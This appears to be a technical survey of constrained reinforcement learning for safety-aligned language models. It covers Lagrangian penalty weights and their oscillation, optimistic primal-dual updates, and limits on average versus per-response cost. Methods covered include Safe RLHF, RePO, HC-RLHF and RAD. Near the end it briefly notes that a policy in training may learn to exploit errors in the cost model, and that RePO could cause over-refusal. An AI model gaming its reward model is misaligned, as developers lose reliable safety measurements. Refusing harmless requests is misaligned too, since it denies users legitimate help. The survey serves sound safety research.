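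On their six simulated robots, average torque ended between 15.2 and 26.7 per cent, and three robots slightly exceeded the 25 per cent limit. The cheetah earned a reward of 1,547, compared with almost none under a fixed weight of 0.1. But for a two-legged walking robot, the same fixed weight produced more reward than the adjustable one (824 against 592) and about half the torque. So adjusting the penalty during training can produce a reasonable weight without a search, but it doesn't always produce the best policy. Tessler and colleagues also gradually reduced λ's step size during training to avoid oscillations.

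Ray and colleagues combined the adjustable penalty with PPO in 2019 and called the result PPO-Lagrangian. They compared it with ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost, on 18 Safety Gym tasks. PPO-Lagrangian reduced the average excess over the cost limit to 2.6 per cent of ordinary PPO's, but it earned only 24 per cent as much reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, which calculates the penalty from scratch at each update, earned 78 per cent of ordinary PPO's reward, but its excess was 59 per cent of ordinary PPO's. Ray and colleagues measured safety during training by the average cost over the whole run. They acknowledged that a steady cost and one that swings widely can have the same average.

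### Damping the swings

Engineers call the standard rule for λ integral control, because λ is a running total of past excesses over the limit. A car's cruise control typically combines integral control with at least one other term. Stooke and colleagues did the same for λ by adding a proportional term, which depends on the current excess, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the cost is rising.

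A proportional term can stop the endless cycle in the seven-round example. Suppose λ is the running total, as before, plus half of the current excess. In round 1, λ jumps to 1.6 and the cost falls to −0.4. In round 2, λ drops to 0.9 and the cost rises to zero. In round 3, λ settles at 1.1 and stays there. Training is then the same as with a fixed-weight reward of R − 1.1C, though nobody knew the right weight in advance. The example is unusually neat because half happens to be the ideal strength for these numbers.

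Stooke and colleagues found the same effect under noisier conditions. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation across a wide range of step sizes while keeping rewards high. Increasing λ's step size alone also removed the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give someone watching the training more time to intervene.

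They also found that the right settings for λ depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the best policy stays the same, but λ must be ten times larger to enforce the limit, and the old step size is too small. They fixed this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Training then went almost identically whether they multiplied or divided the rewards by ten. The problem seems relevant to Safe RLHF, where both scores come from models with arbitrary scales. The researchers retrain those models in every round, so a step size that works in one round may work poorly in the next.

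Researchers were still working on oscillation in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and shows that the standard and PID rules are special cases of it. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds a penalty on the square of the excess, which made λ steadier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar penalty in the harder case where a neural network sets a different λ for each state. The network makes the oscillation worse, partly because it can lose what it learned about a dangerous state once the policy stops visiting it.

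### A safe average and an unsafe last policy

Many mathematical guarantees for this kind of training apply to the average of all the policies it produces, not to the last one. The seven-round example shows why averages are easier to control. Over a full cycle of six rounds, errors in opposite directions cancel, so the mean cost averages exactly zero and λ averages exactly 1.1. But a developer who stops at round 7 gets a policy with a mean cost of 0.6.

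A developer could use the average by saving the policy from every round and picking one at random to answer each request. The mean cost over many requests would then meet the limit. But the developer would have to store many copies of a large model, and some users would still get an unsafe policy. Averaging the networks' internal weights would take less storage, but the resulting network might behave quite differently from the mixture. Developers normally deploy the last policy or one saved near the end of training.

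Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, give guarantees of this kind for a family of problems that includes constrained reinforcement learning. One limits the average error over all iterations, and another applies to an algorithm that returns the policy from a randomly chosen iteration. When they tried the first algorithm on a 70-million-parameter language model, its training objective fell, as expected.

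The proof by Tessler and colleagues covers the last policy, but only if λ changes much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the policy may therefore break the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

The last policy can even get steadily worse as training continues. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a problem whose simplest version has two numbers, x and y. Training adjusts x to raise the product xy and y to lower it, and the solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the pair spirals outwards, and each step increases its distance from the solution by about 0.5 per cent. After 100 steps, it is 64 per cent further away than at the start.

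### Updating against a prediction

Li and colleagues propose a method called optimistic primal–dual, which adds a trial move to each update. The algorithm first makes a trial update of the policy and of λ, using the previous trial values. It then returns to where it started and makes the real update, using the trial λ to update the policy and the trial policy's cost to update λ. Each is therefore updated using an estimate of the other's next value instead of its old value.

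They proved that the last policy and the last λ converge to the solution, with their combined distance from it bounded by a quantity that shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The proof requires that

- some policy meets every limit with room to spare,
- all scores stay within fixed bounds,
- the starting model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability, and
- each update finds the exact best probabilities for all responses.

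The last condition is unrealistic for a neural network, which can't set the probability of each response independently. For networks, Li and colleagues proved a weaker result with further assumptions, including a cap on the average error in each update. Under these assumptions, the last policy ends up within some distance of the solution, but that distance may be large. If the shrinking factor is 0.99, the bound allows up to 200 times the error term from a single step. That error term also depends on the minimum probability of a response, which is tiny for long texts. The result gives a reason to expect more stable training, but probably not a useful estimate of how close a real chatbot gets to its limit.

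In a test with one prompt and two possible responses, the more rewarding response was unsafe, and the limit allowed the policy to choose it at most 30 per cent of the time. The standard method kept oscillating, while the optimistic method settled on the solution.

For language models, Li and colleagues use a simpler version. The policy trains with ordinary PPO, and only λ's update looks ahead. Where the standard rule uses the current excess over the limit, theirs uses

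2 × current excess − previous excess

In round 2 of the earlier example, the excess has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, so this expression equals −0.2 and λ would already start to fall, although the cost is still above the limit. The expression also equals the current excess plus the change since the last round. Over many rounds, those changes add up to a term proportional to the current excess. Apart from the use of ln λ, this term is the one that Stooke and colleagues introduced in 2020, with its strength set equal to the step size.

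Li and colleagues tested the optimistic method on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. They chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The policy's step size was about five times the value Dai and colleagues used, and the step size for λ was 50 times their first-round value. With these step sizes, the optimistic method ended within the cost limit, and the standard method had worse safety scores. The optimistic method also scored better for both helpfulness and safety on test prompts.

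This is good evidence that the look-ahead helps when λ moves too fast, but weaker evidence that the resulting chatbot is safer, because the scores came from the reward and cost models rather than from people. The experiment does not show how much the method would improve training at the gentler settings that Dai and colleagues used, or whether it would do better than a well-tuned proportional term.

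## When a cost limit is equivalent to a fixed-weight reward

If λ settles at a constant value during training, the policy from then on maximises R − λC with a fixed weight. A designer who had known that weight in advance could have used it from the start. In some control tasks, a cost limit can still express something that a single reward can't, but in theory it can't for language models trained with a KL penalty.

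### Two policies and a tie

Suppose the delivery robot has only two policies. Policy A earns an average reward of 10 at an average cost of 4, policy B earns 2 at no cost, and the cost limit is 1. Always using A would break the limit, but the robot can do better than always using B by choosing between the two at random before each run. If it uses A a quarter of the time, its average cost is 1 and its average reward is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. Using A more often would increase the reward but break the limit.

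With a fixed weight *w* on cost, A scores 10 − 4*w* and B always scores 2.

| Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of the mixture | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | Always A |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Any |
| 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | Always B |

At a weight of 2, the mixture ties with every other policy, including always using A, which incurs four times the permitted cost. No weight makes the mixture the only best policy.

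An adjustable λ oscillates around 2 here, so the robot uses A in some rounds and B in others. Over many rounds it uses A a quarter of the time, but no single round produces the mixture.

Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls it a fallacy to think that the right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never randomises. If the right multiplier were enough, the constrained problem would have one too, but in the robot example it doesn't. He compares the tie between policies to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, but only the evenly random one stays safe once the opponent can respond. Likewise, the mixture is the only tied policy that remains best when λ can change in response.

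He also simulated a similar problem with two actions. When λ changed more slowly than the policy, as the proof by Tessler and colleagues requires, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. The policy settled on the mixture only when λ changed faster than the policy did.

### What a single reward cannot express

The example belongs to a wider debate about computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward can capture any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that a suitable reward exists if and only if someone's preferences satisfy five axioms. They also showed that constrained problems can violate two of these axioms. Their example has four possible histories, but the robot's two policies are enough to show this.

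The first is independence. If you prefer X to Y, you must also prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z at the same odds. A designer with a cost limit of 1 prefers B to A, because A breaks the limit. Suppose the designer must instead choose between two lotteries. One gives A with a one-in-four chance and B otherwise, and the other gives B either way. The first lottery meets the limit on average and earns an average of 4, while the second earns 2, so the designer now prefers the lottery with A in it, which violates independence.

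The second is continuity, which requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Let X be the quarter mixture, Y be B and Z be A. The mixture alone is better than B, but adding even a tiny chance of A breaks the limit and makes it worse than B, so no lottery between the mixture and A is exactly as good as B.

It is debatable whether this counts against scalar rewards or against limits. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that animals have goals of this kind, because physiological variables have lethal bounds. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk under a limit might do best to forage half the time. But a designer who calls A unacceptable and still lets the agent choose it at random looks inconsistent, unless what matters is the total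 over many runs.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, which requires a reward to rank all policies correctly and not just have the right optimum. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also compare mediocre ones. They proved that a reward based only on the current state and action can match a ranking over several objectives only if a weighted sum of those objectives also does. No such reward can match the ranking set by a cost limit, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the limit.

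In the robot example, let *p* be the share of runs in which the robot uses A. Policies improve as *p* rises to 0.25 and get worse after that. The weighted sum, 2 + (8 − 4*w*)*p*, is linear in *p*, so no fixed *w* can make it peak at 0.25.

The weaker test requires only that the desired policy score highest. Skalse and Abate found that a reward meeting this test exists for any policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises. A designer could, for instance, reward the robot for each action the desired policy would take, but would already need to know that policy.

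### When the robot may not randomise

Szepesvári points out that engineers may not want a system that chooses at random, because its decisions are hard to explain or reproduce. But a fixed weight can fail even when randomness is ruled out. Suppose the robot has a third policy, D, which earns 3.5 at a cost of 1. D is now the best single policy within the limit. But it outscores B only at weights below 1.5 and A only at weights above about 2.17, so no weight selects it.

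*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes this general point in reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, and noted that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises, those in a dip in the curve of possible trade-offs. D lies in such a dip, because a random mixture of A and B would earn 4 at the same cost. If D earned 5, any weight between about 1.67 and 3 would select it.

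How much this matters depends on the shape of the curve. If a robot has many intermediate policies, each slightly safer and slightly slower than the last, the curve may have no dips, and a fixed weight could then produce the same result as a cost limit.

### How a KL penalty breaks the tie

For language models, the KL penalty gives the curve the shape needed for this equivalence. With the penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, while keeping the average cost under its limit. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derived the exact solution. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result in terms of reward and cost.

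Take one prompt and a fixed λ. Let π₀ be the probability that the starting model gives a response, and π the probability under the new policy. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't bring any gain, so the quantity

R − λC − β × ln(π / π₀)

must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

π = π₀ × exp((R − λC) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is therefore the starting model, reweighted towards responses with a high reward and a low cost. Any other policy scores lower, by β times its divergence from this one, so ties are impossible.

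Raising λ lowers the policy's average cost or leaves it unchanged. Let λ* be the value at which the average cost equals the limit, or zero if the policy meets the limit without a penalty. The reweighted policy at λ* maximizes the fixed-weight reward R − λ*C with the same KL penalty. It also solves the constrained problem, because any other policy has a lower total of reward minus the KL and cost penalties. If that other policy is within the limit, its cost penalty is no larger, so its reward minus KL penalty must be lower.

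In the earlier example, suppose A and B are two responses to a prompt, and the starting model gives each a probability of one half. With β = 1, λ* is 2.27, and the best policy for R − 2.27C gives A a probability of 25 per cent. The table shows the results for other values of β and for cases where the designer's weight is slightly wrong.

| β | λ* | Share of A at λ* | Weight 0.1 too low | Weight 0.1 too high |
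|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.275 | 25% | 33% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 2.027 | 25% | 95% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 2.003 | 25% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

With a weak KL penalty, the fixed weight works only if it is almost exactly right. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their assistant, though the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores. Real chatbots are probably less sensitive to the weight than the table suggests, because they answer many prompts and the weight at which the preferred response changes is different for each one. The average cost therefore changes more gradually.

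### The conditions for equivalence

The result depends on three conditions. First, some policy must have an average cost strictly below the limit. To show what happens as this condition becomes harder to satisfy, Chittepu and colleagues calculated λ* for a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, under a series of limits and used R − λ*C to choose among 20 sampled responses.

| Cost limit | λ* | Average cost |
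|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | None | Limit out of reach |

Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplied the weight λ* by more than ten, and no weight was large enough to meet a limit of −5.00. A designer tuning the weight by hand would find it hard to guess these weights, or to tell whether a limit was impossible to meet or the weight was still too low.

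Second, R and C must stay fixed. Safe RLHF retrains both models in every round, so a λ* calculated for one round is generally wrong for the next. The learned scores also contain errors. Huang and colleagues proved that small errors in the cost model lead to correspondingly small violations of the limit, but they measured those errors on the starting model's responses. The cost model may be much less accurate on responses from a policy that has moved far from the starting model.

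Third, the optimisation must be exact, as if training could set the probability of each response separately. Li and colleagues, who proposed the optimistic updates, treat Huang and colleagues' approach and Safe RLHF as two versions of one procedure. Huang and colleagues use the exact best policy for each λ, while Safe RLHF adjusts a network in a limited number of approximate steps towards that policy.

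The equivalence can fail for a network's parameters even when it holds for probabilities. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a single parameter *x* between 0 and 90 degrees. The task is to minimise cos *x* while keeping sin *x* below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. But any fixed weight on sin *x* below 1 sends *x* to 90 degrees, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 sends it to 0. An adjustable weight with enough damping reached the right answer at every limit they tried. Choosing at random between 0 and 90 degrees would do better still, with cos *x* and sin *x* both averaging 0.5, but a network has only one set of parameters at a time.

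The theory seems to hold up reasonably well in one test. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. By reweighting these samples, they could predict the average cost at any λ without training a policy. They calculated λ* for eight safety margins and trained a policy with each value. The policies came close to the predicted gains in safety and nearly met their margins. Because the predictions and the measurements both relied on the same cost model, the test shows that the optimisation was accurate enough but doesn't establish that the responses were safe.

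### What a limit still adds

Under these conditions, the advantage of specifying a limit is that the training procedure finds λ* and can find it again when the setup changes. Suppose a developer has tuned the weight to 2.27 in the example with β = 1, then switches to a starting model that gives response A 80 per cent of the time instead of 50. With the old weight, the new policy gives A 57 per cent of the time, and its average cost is 2.3, above the limit of 1. Meeting the limit now requires a weight of 2.62. A developer who had specified the limit would get this weight by running the same procedure again.

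Changes in the prompts can have the same effect, but a limit helps only if the developer recalculates the weight. λ stops changing once training ends, so a policy trained under a limit is no better protected against a new kind of user than one trained with the same fixed weight. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their λ* may be wrong if the prompts used to calculate it differ from those in deployment, so they use a value near the top of the range of plausible estimates.

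Finding a weight by trial and error can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full runs to find a penalty that made an image classifier use half of its parameters, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. On another task, an adjustable penalty hit its target across step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, while no fixed penalty from the same range of values did. This advantage is smaller for language models, because Huang and colleagues' calculation needs only sampled responses and a quick search. Their method still starts from a limit, but λ doesn't need to change during training.

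Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits carry over to new models and tasks more easily than weights do. That is plausible for memory use or collisions, which have natural units, but less convincing for learned costs. Chittepu and colleagues had to choose a new limit as well as a new weight when changing models. They set the limit at −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, because Llama's average cost was already low before any safety training.

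An absolute limit requires the cost model to have a meaningful zero point, but a fixed weight doesn't, because Z absorbs any constant added to every cost. Huang and colleagues avoid the need for a zero point by requiring the policy to be safer than the starting model by a given margin, which a cost model trained on comparisons alone can measure. If the starting model is very harmful, the policy may improve by a large margin and still be harmful.

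The fixed-weight reward R − λ*C still uses separate models for helpfulness and harm, so the equivalence doesn't show that a single reward model trained on overall preferences would do as well. Keeping the scores separate also makes it easier to change the balance between them later, which Vamplew and colleagues claim as an advantage of separate rewards in general.

Ramirez and colleagues' last argument is that a cost limit makes developers more accountable than a penalty weight does. A developer who lowers a penalty weight can describe the change as routine tuning, even though it relaxes a safety requirement. Raising a stated limit is a visible decision, and outsiders can check whether the system meets the limit. If the cost is learned, they would also need access to the cost model and some evidence of what its scores mean.

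## What a limit on average cost allows

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful responses, even when the cost model scores every response correctly. Suppose a chatbot answers ten prompts. Nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of +8. The average is −0.1, so the policy meets a limit of zero, although one of the ten responses is harmful.

A limit on every response would exclude this policy. Because such a limit is hard to enforce in training, Dai and colleagues settled for one on the average, with the margin *d* to control how often harmful responses occur. But that also depends on how safe the other responses are. If harmful responses have an average cost of *h* and safe ones an average of −*s*, the largest share of harmful responses that the limit allows is

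(s − d) / (s + h)

With *s* = 1, *h* = 8 and no margin, the limit allows 11 per cent of responses to be harmful. If training lowers the cost of safe responses to −10, that share rises to 56 per cent, and a margin of 3 reduces it only to 39 per cent. Yet an especially cautious answer to one user does not help another user who receives a harmful one.

The robot benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because their costs are never negative. A step without a collision costs 0, so it can't cancel out a collision. Offsetting became possible when researchers learned a cost with zero in the middle of its scale, which allowed some steps to have negative costs.

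### Penalising only the excess

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, treats every cost below zero as zero. The policy maximises

average of [R − λ × max(C, 0)] − β × KL

In the example, the average of max(C, 0) is 0.8, and the policy can lower it only by changing the harmful response. Because max(C, 0) is never negative, its average is zero only if it is zero for every response. Requiring this average to be zero therefore requires every response to have a cost C of zero or less.

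After each batch, λ grows in proportion to the average excess, up to a cap, and it never falls. Without the cap, λ would keep rising, because a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability and the average excess therefore never quite reaches zero. Because λ is capped, a high enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for a slightly unsafe response, so RePO works towards a limit on every response but doesn't guarantee one.

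PPO adjusts a policy according to how much better or worse a response scored than expected, but a response can have a lower cost than expected and still be unsafe. Peng and colleagues therefore split each batch by the cost itself. Responses with a cost of zero or less train the policy on helpfulness alone, and the rest train it on the same weighted mixture of reward and cost as in Safe RLHF.

They first tested whether offsetting happens in practice. On one set of training prompts, Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with Safe RLHF's limit made the model only slightly safer on those prompts. Across their tests, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe at the end of training with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few per batch with RePO.

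The main experiment used two starting models and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. GPT-4o also judged safety, mostly on prompts from other datasets.

| Policy | Average cost | Responses with a cost of zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B with RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
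| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF shows the problem most clearly. Its average cost was almost seven points below the limit, yet the cost model scored nearly a quarter of its responses as harmful.

Peng and colleagues attribute RePO's advantage to the changed penalty, but other settings also differed. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a policy that Dai and colleagues had released. For Llama, they trained both policies themselves but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO.

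Penalising only the excess also makes the method more sensitive to mistakes in the cost model. In an average, a score that is too high can cancel out one that is too low. Under RePO, a harmless response wrongly scored +2 incurs the full penalty whatever the other scores are, which could lead to over-refusal.

### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit and colleagues use the same operation in a different order. Their penalty is

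λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

with a constant λ. Because they average the costs before removing negative values, safe responses can still offset harmful ones. The nine-and-one policy has an average of −0.1, so it incurs no penalty at all. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average. They reject a limit on every response as brittle, although they also criticise Safe RLHF for offering no guarantee for individual responses.

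The fixed penalty solves a different problem, the tie between the delivery robot's two policies. No ordinary fixed weight could single out the best mixture, which used policy A (reward 10, cost 4) a quarter of the time and policy B (reward 2, no cost) otherwise. With the new penalty and the same limit of 1, using A for a share *p* of runs scores

2 + 8p − λ × max(4p − 1, 0)

This rises until *p* reaches a quarter. After that it falls if λ is greater than 2, so any such λ gives the right mixture. The designer doesn't need to find an exact value of λ or change it during training.

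Pandit and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the best policy can exceed the limit. Suppose average rewards lie between 0 and 10, and the designer tolerates an excess of 0.5. With λ at 20, the penalty for any larger excess would be more than 10 points, which is greater than the highest possible reward, so a policy within the limit would score higher. Their theorem also allows negative rewards, but they overlooked these in the proof. For rewards between −10 and 10, the argument requires a λ of 40.

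In theory, a very large penalty weight λ is harmless because the penalty disappears once the average is within the limit. In practice, with λ set to 30, all the plotted responses were in the safe region, but many scored low for helpfulness, probably because each breach of the limit then causes a very large correction. When λ could vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. A developer therefore still has to find a suitable weight by experiment.

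Changing only the penalty improved safety both on JailbreakBench and on the team's own test prompts. On the team's prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 64.0 to 70.3 per cent with Safe RLHF's cost model and from 75.3 to 93.6 per cent with the team's cost model. Neither penalty prevents offsetting, so the improvement must have another cause, perhaps steadier training or a stronger penalty.

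Their cost model does more than their penalty to limit how far safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Its scores are probabilities, which can't fall below 0, so even a very safe response can't score far below the limit. With a limit of 0.1, for example, at most a tenth of responses can have a cost of 1.

Pandit and colleagues do penalise individual responses when the trained model is in use. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and a program selects the one with the highest value of R − λ × max(C − limit, 0). A human expert judged the selected response safe for 76 of 80 prompts, compared with 49 of 80 for a Safe RLHF policy under the same procedure. This procedure requires generating ten times as much text.

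### Testing a policy before release

A developer can estimate a policy's average cost only from a sample of its responses, and the estimate may be too low. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside, train the policy on the rest and then calculate an upper bound on its average cost from its responses to the unused prompts:

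upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √m

Here *m* is the number of test responses, and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. For 90 per cent confidence and a large sample, *t* is about 1.28. If the upper bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the original model.

The nine-and-one policy can pass this test with a large enough sample. Its costs have a standard deviation of 2.7. With 1,000 test responses in the same proportions, the upper bound is +0.009, so it narrowly fails. With 4,000, the upper bound is −0.045 and it passes. The larger sample makes the estimate of the average more certain, but a tenth of the responses are still harmful.

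HC-RLHF is stricter during training, so that the final policy is likely to pass. It requires

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ limit

where *K* depends on the batch size, the size of the test set and the desired confidence. With batches of 64 and 4,000 test responses, *K* would be about 0.69. A policy whose costs varied as much as in the example would then need an average below about −1.9. This discourages occasional very harmful responses, but it can also discourage unusually safe ones, because both increase the standard deviation.

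Chittepu and colleagues proved that, at a confidence level of 90 per cent, the algorithm has at most a 10 per cent chance of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds the limit. This doesn't mean that 90 per cent of responses are safe, or that a returned policy is 90 per cent likely to meet the limit. If training produced 100 policies that all exceeded the limit, the algorithm might return up to about ten of them by luck, and every returned policy would then be over the limit.

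The proof assumes that the test responses are independent, that their average is approximately normally distributed, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The paper also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality that doesn't assume normality, but its margin is much wider. If costs can lie anywhere between −20 and 20, the margin for 4,000 responses is 0.68 instead of 0.05.

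The researchers ran the algorithm 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples each time, and it never returned a policy above the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4 per cent of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every policy passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test detects policies that exceed the limit. In a single comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

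These limits are hard to interpret because the cost model learned only from harm rankings, which don't fix a zero point for its scale. The algorithm can establish with high confidence that a policy's average cost is below a limit, but it is unclear how much harm that limit allows.

### Comparing whole distributions

A developer could also compare the policy's costs with the starting model's across the whole range, from the safest responses to the most harmful. If the policy's cost is no higher at any percentile, its costs are lower in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, built a training method called RAD around this idea. Its constraint is

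average over percentiles of max(starting model's cost − policy's cost, 0) ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement. The experiments used a κ of 10.

This formula doesn't enforce dominance, because it counts improvements and ignores percentiles that get worse. Suppose each model gives five responses, sorted by cost.

| Position | Starting model's cost | Policy's cost | Improvement | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
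| Safest | −2 | −16 | 14 | 14 |
| Second | −1 | −15 | 14 | 14 |
| Third | 0 | −14 | 14 | 14 |
| Fourth | 1 | −13 | 14 | 14 |
| Most harmful | 2 | 20 | −18 | 0 |

The counted improvements average 11.2, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though its worst response is far more harmful than before. Its average cost has fallen by only 7.6, so it would have failed a requirement to lower the average by 10. With equal weight on all percentiles, RAD's constraint as written is weaker than a limit on the average, because every policy that lowers the average by κ satisfies it, and so do some that don't. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds in full only if no percentile gets worse, and report that any worsening typically shrinks towards zero by the end of training.

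RAD can give some percentiles more weight than others, which is more useful for preventing rare harms. One option puts all the weight on the worst tenth of responses, whose average cost is known in finance as the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The nine-and-one policy has a CVaR of 8, however safe the other nine responses are. Other options increase the weight gradually as responses become more harmful.

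To train the policy, RAD samples two responses per prompt, scores them and computes the percentiles of their costs. It compares these with the starting model's percentiles using optimal transport, a method for finding the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. A smoothed version of this comparison shows how much a small change at each percentile would help. Each response then earns its reward plus a bonus for every percentile value that its cost doesn't exceed, and λ adjusts the size of the bonuses.

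Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings. For comparison, they set Safe RLHF's limit at −10, because the starting model's average cost was about zero. The table shows the share of responses that the cost model scored as safe, and GPT-4o-mini's preferences on HarmBench, a benchmark of adversarial prompts that neither method used in training.

| Weighting in RAD | Scored safe | RAD judged less harmful | Safe RLHF judged less harmful | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
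|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% | Similar |
| 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% | Lower |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% | Lower |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% | Lower |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% | Similar |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% | Similar |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% | Similar |

Of Safe RLHF's responses, 93 per cent were safe. Equal weighting did no better, as the algebra would suggest, but most weightings that emphasised the harmful end did slightly better. On HarmBench, many of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, and the exponential and power weightings have the clearest advantage.

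A limit on average cost can miss how harmful the worst responses are. The CVaR policy had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's policy, but its worst tenth of responses had lower costs. A developer who compared only averages would have picked Safe RLHF's policy, even though its worst responses were more harmful.

### Learned costs and unfamiliar prompts

All four methods control the cost model's scores, so none of their guarantees covers harm that the model fails to detect. If the cost model assigns a score of −5 to dangerous medical advice, RePO treats the advice as safe, and HC-RLHF's test counts it in the policy's favour. A larger test set doesn't help, because the same cost model scores the additional responses. A policy in training may also learn to exploit such errors.

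Testing against people's judgements is possible but takes more labour. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) limits the CVaR of human scores, using machine ratings to help choose the responses. In its experiments, the method kept this risk at the chosen level on held-out data, and it needed fewer sampled responses when the machine ratings agreed more closely with the human ones. A better cost model would therefore reduce the sampling needed for such a guarantee, which would still apply to the human scores.

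New prompts are a separate problem. RePO's training penalises harmful responses only to the prompts it samples, and HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same. Its designers point out that harmful requests may become more common after release, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Suppose a policy has an average cost of −2 on ordinary prompts and +8 on a new kind of jailbreak. The overall average is −1.5 if these jailbreaks make up 5 per cent of the test prompts, but rises to +0.5 if they make up 25 per cent of real traffic, even with the same policy and cost model. A limit on every response avoids this dependence on the mix, but only for prompts on which the policy meets the limit.

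### Helpfulness and computation

A stricter limit should reduce helpfulness or leave it unchanged. Every policy that keeps the cost of each response at or below zero also keeps the average at or below zero, so perfect training under the looser limit would do at least as well on reward minus the KL penalty. Yet RePO, which uses the stricter limit, raised Alpaca-7B's average reward by 1.01 points, while the Safe RLHF policy, trained with the looser one, scored 0.71 points below the original model. The Safe RLHF policy had pushed its average cost more than 12 points below zero, so it had probably given up helpfulness for safety that the limit didn't require. Comparing the two rewards would better show how much a stricter limit reduces helpfulness if the Safe RLHF policy had stopped closer to its limit.

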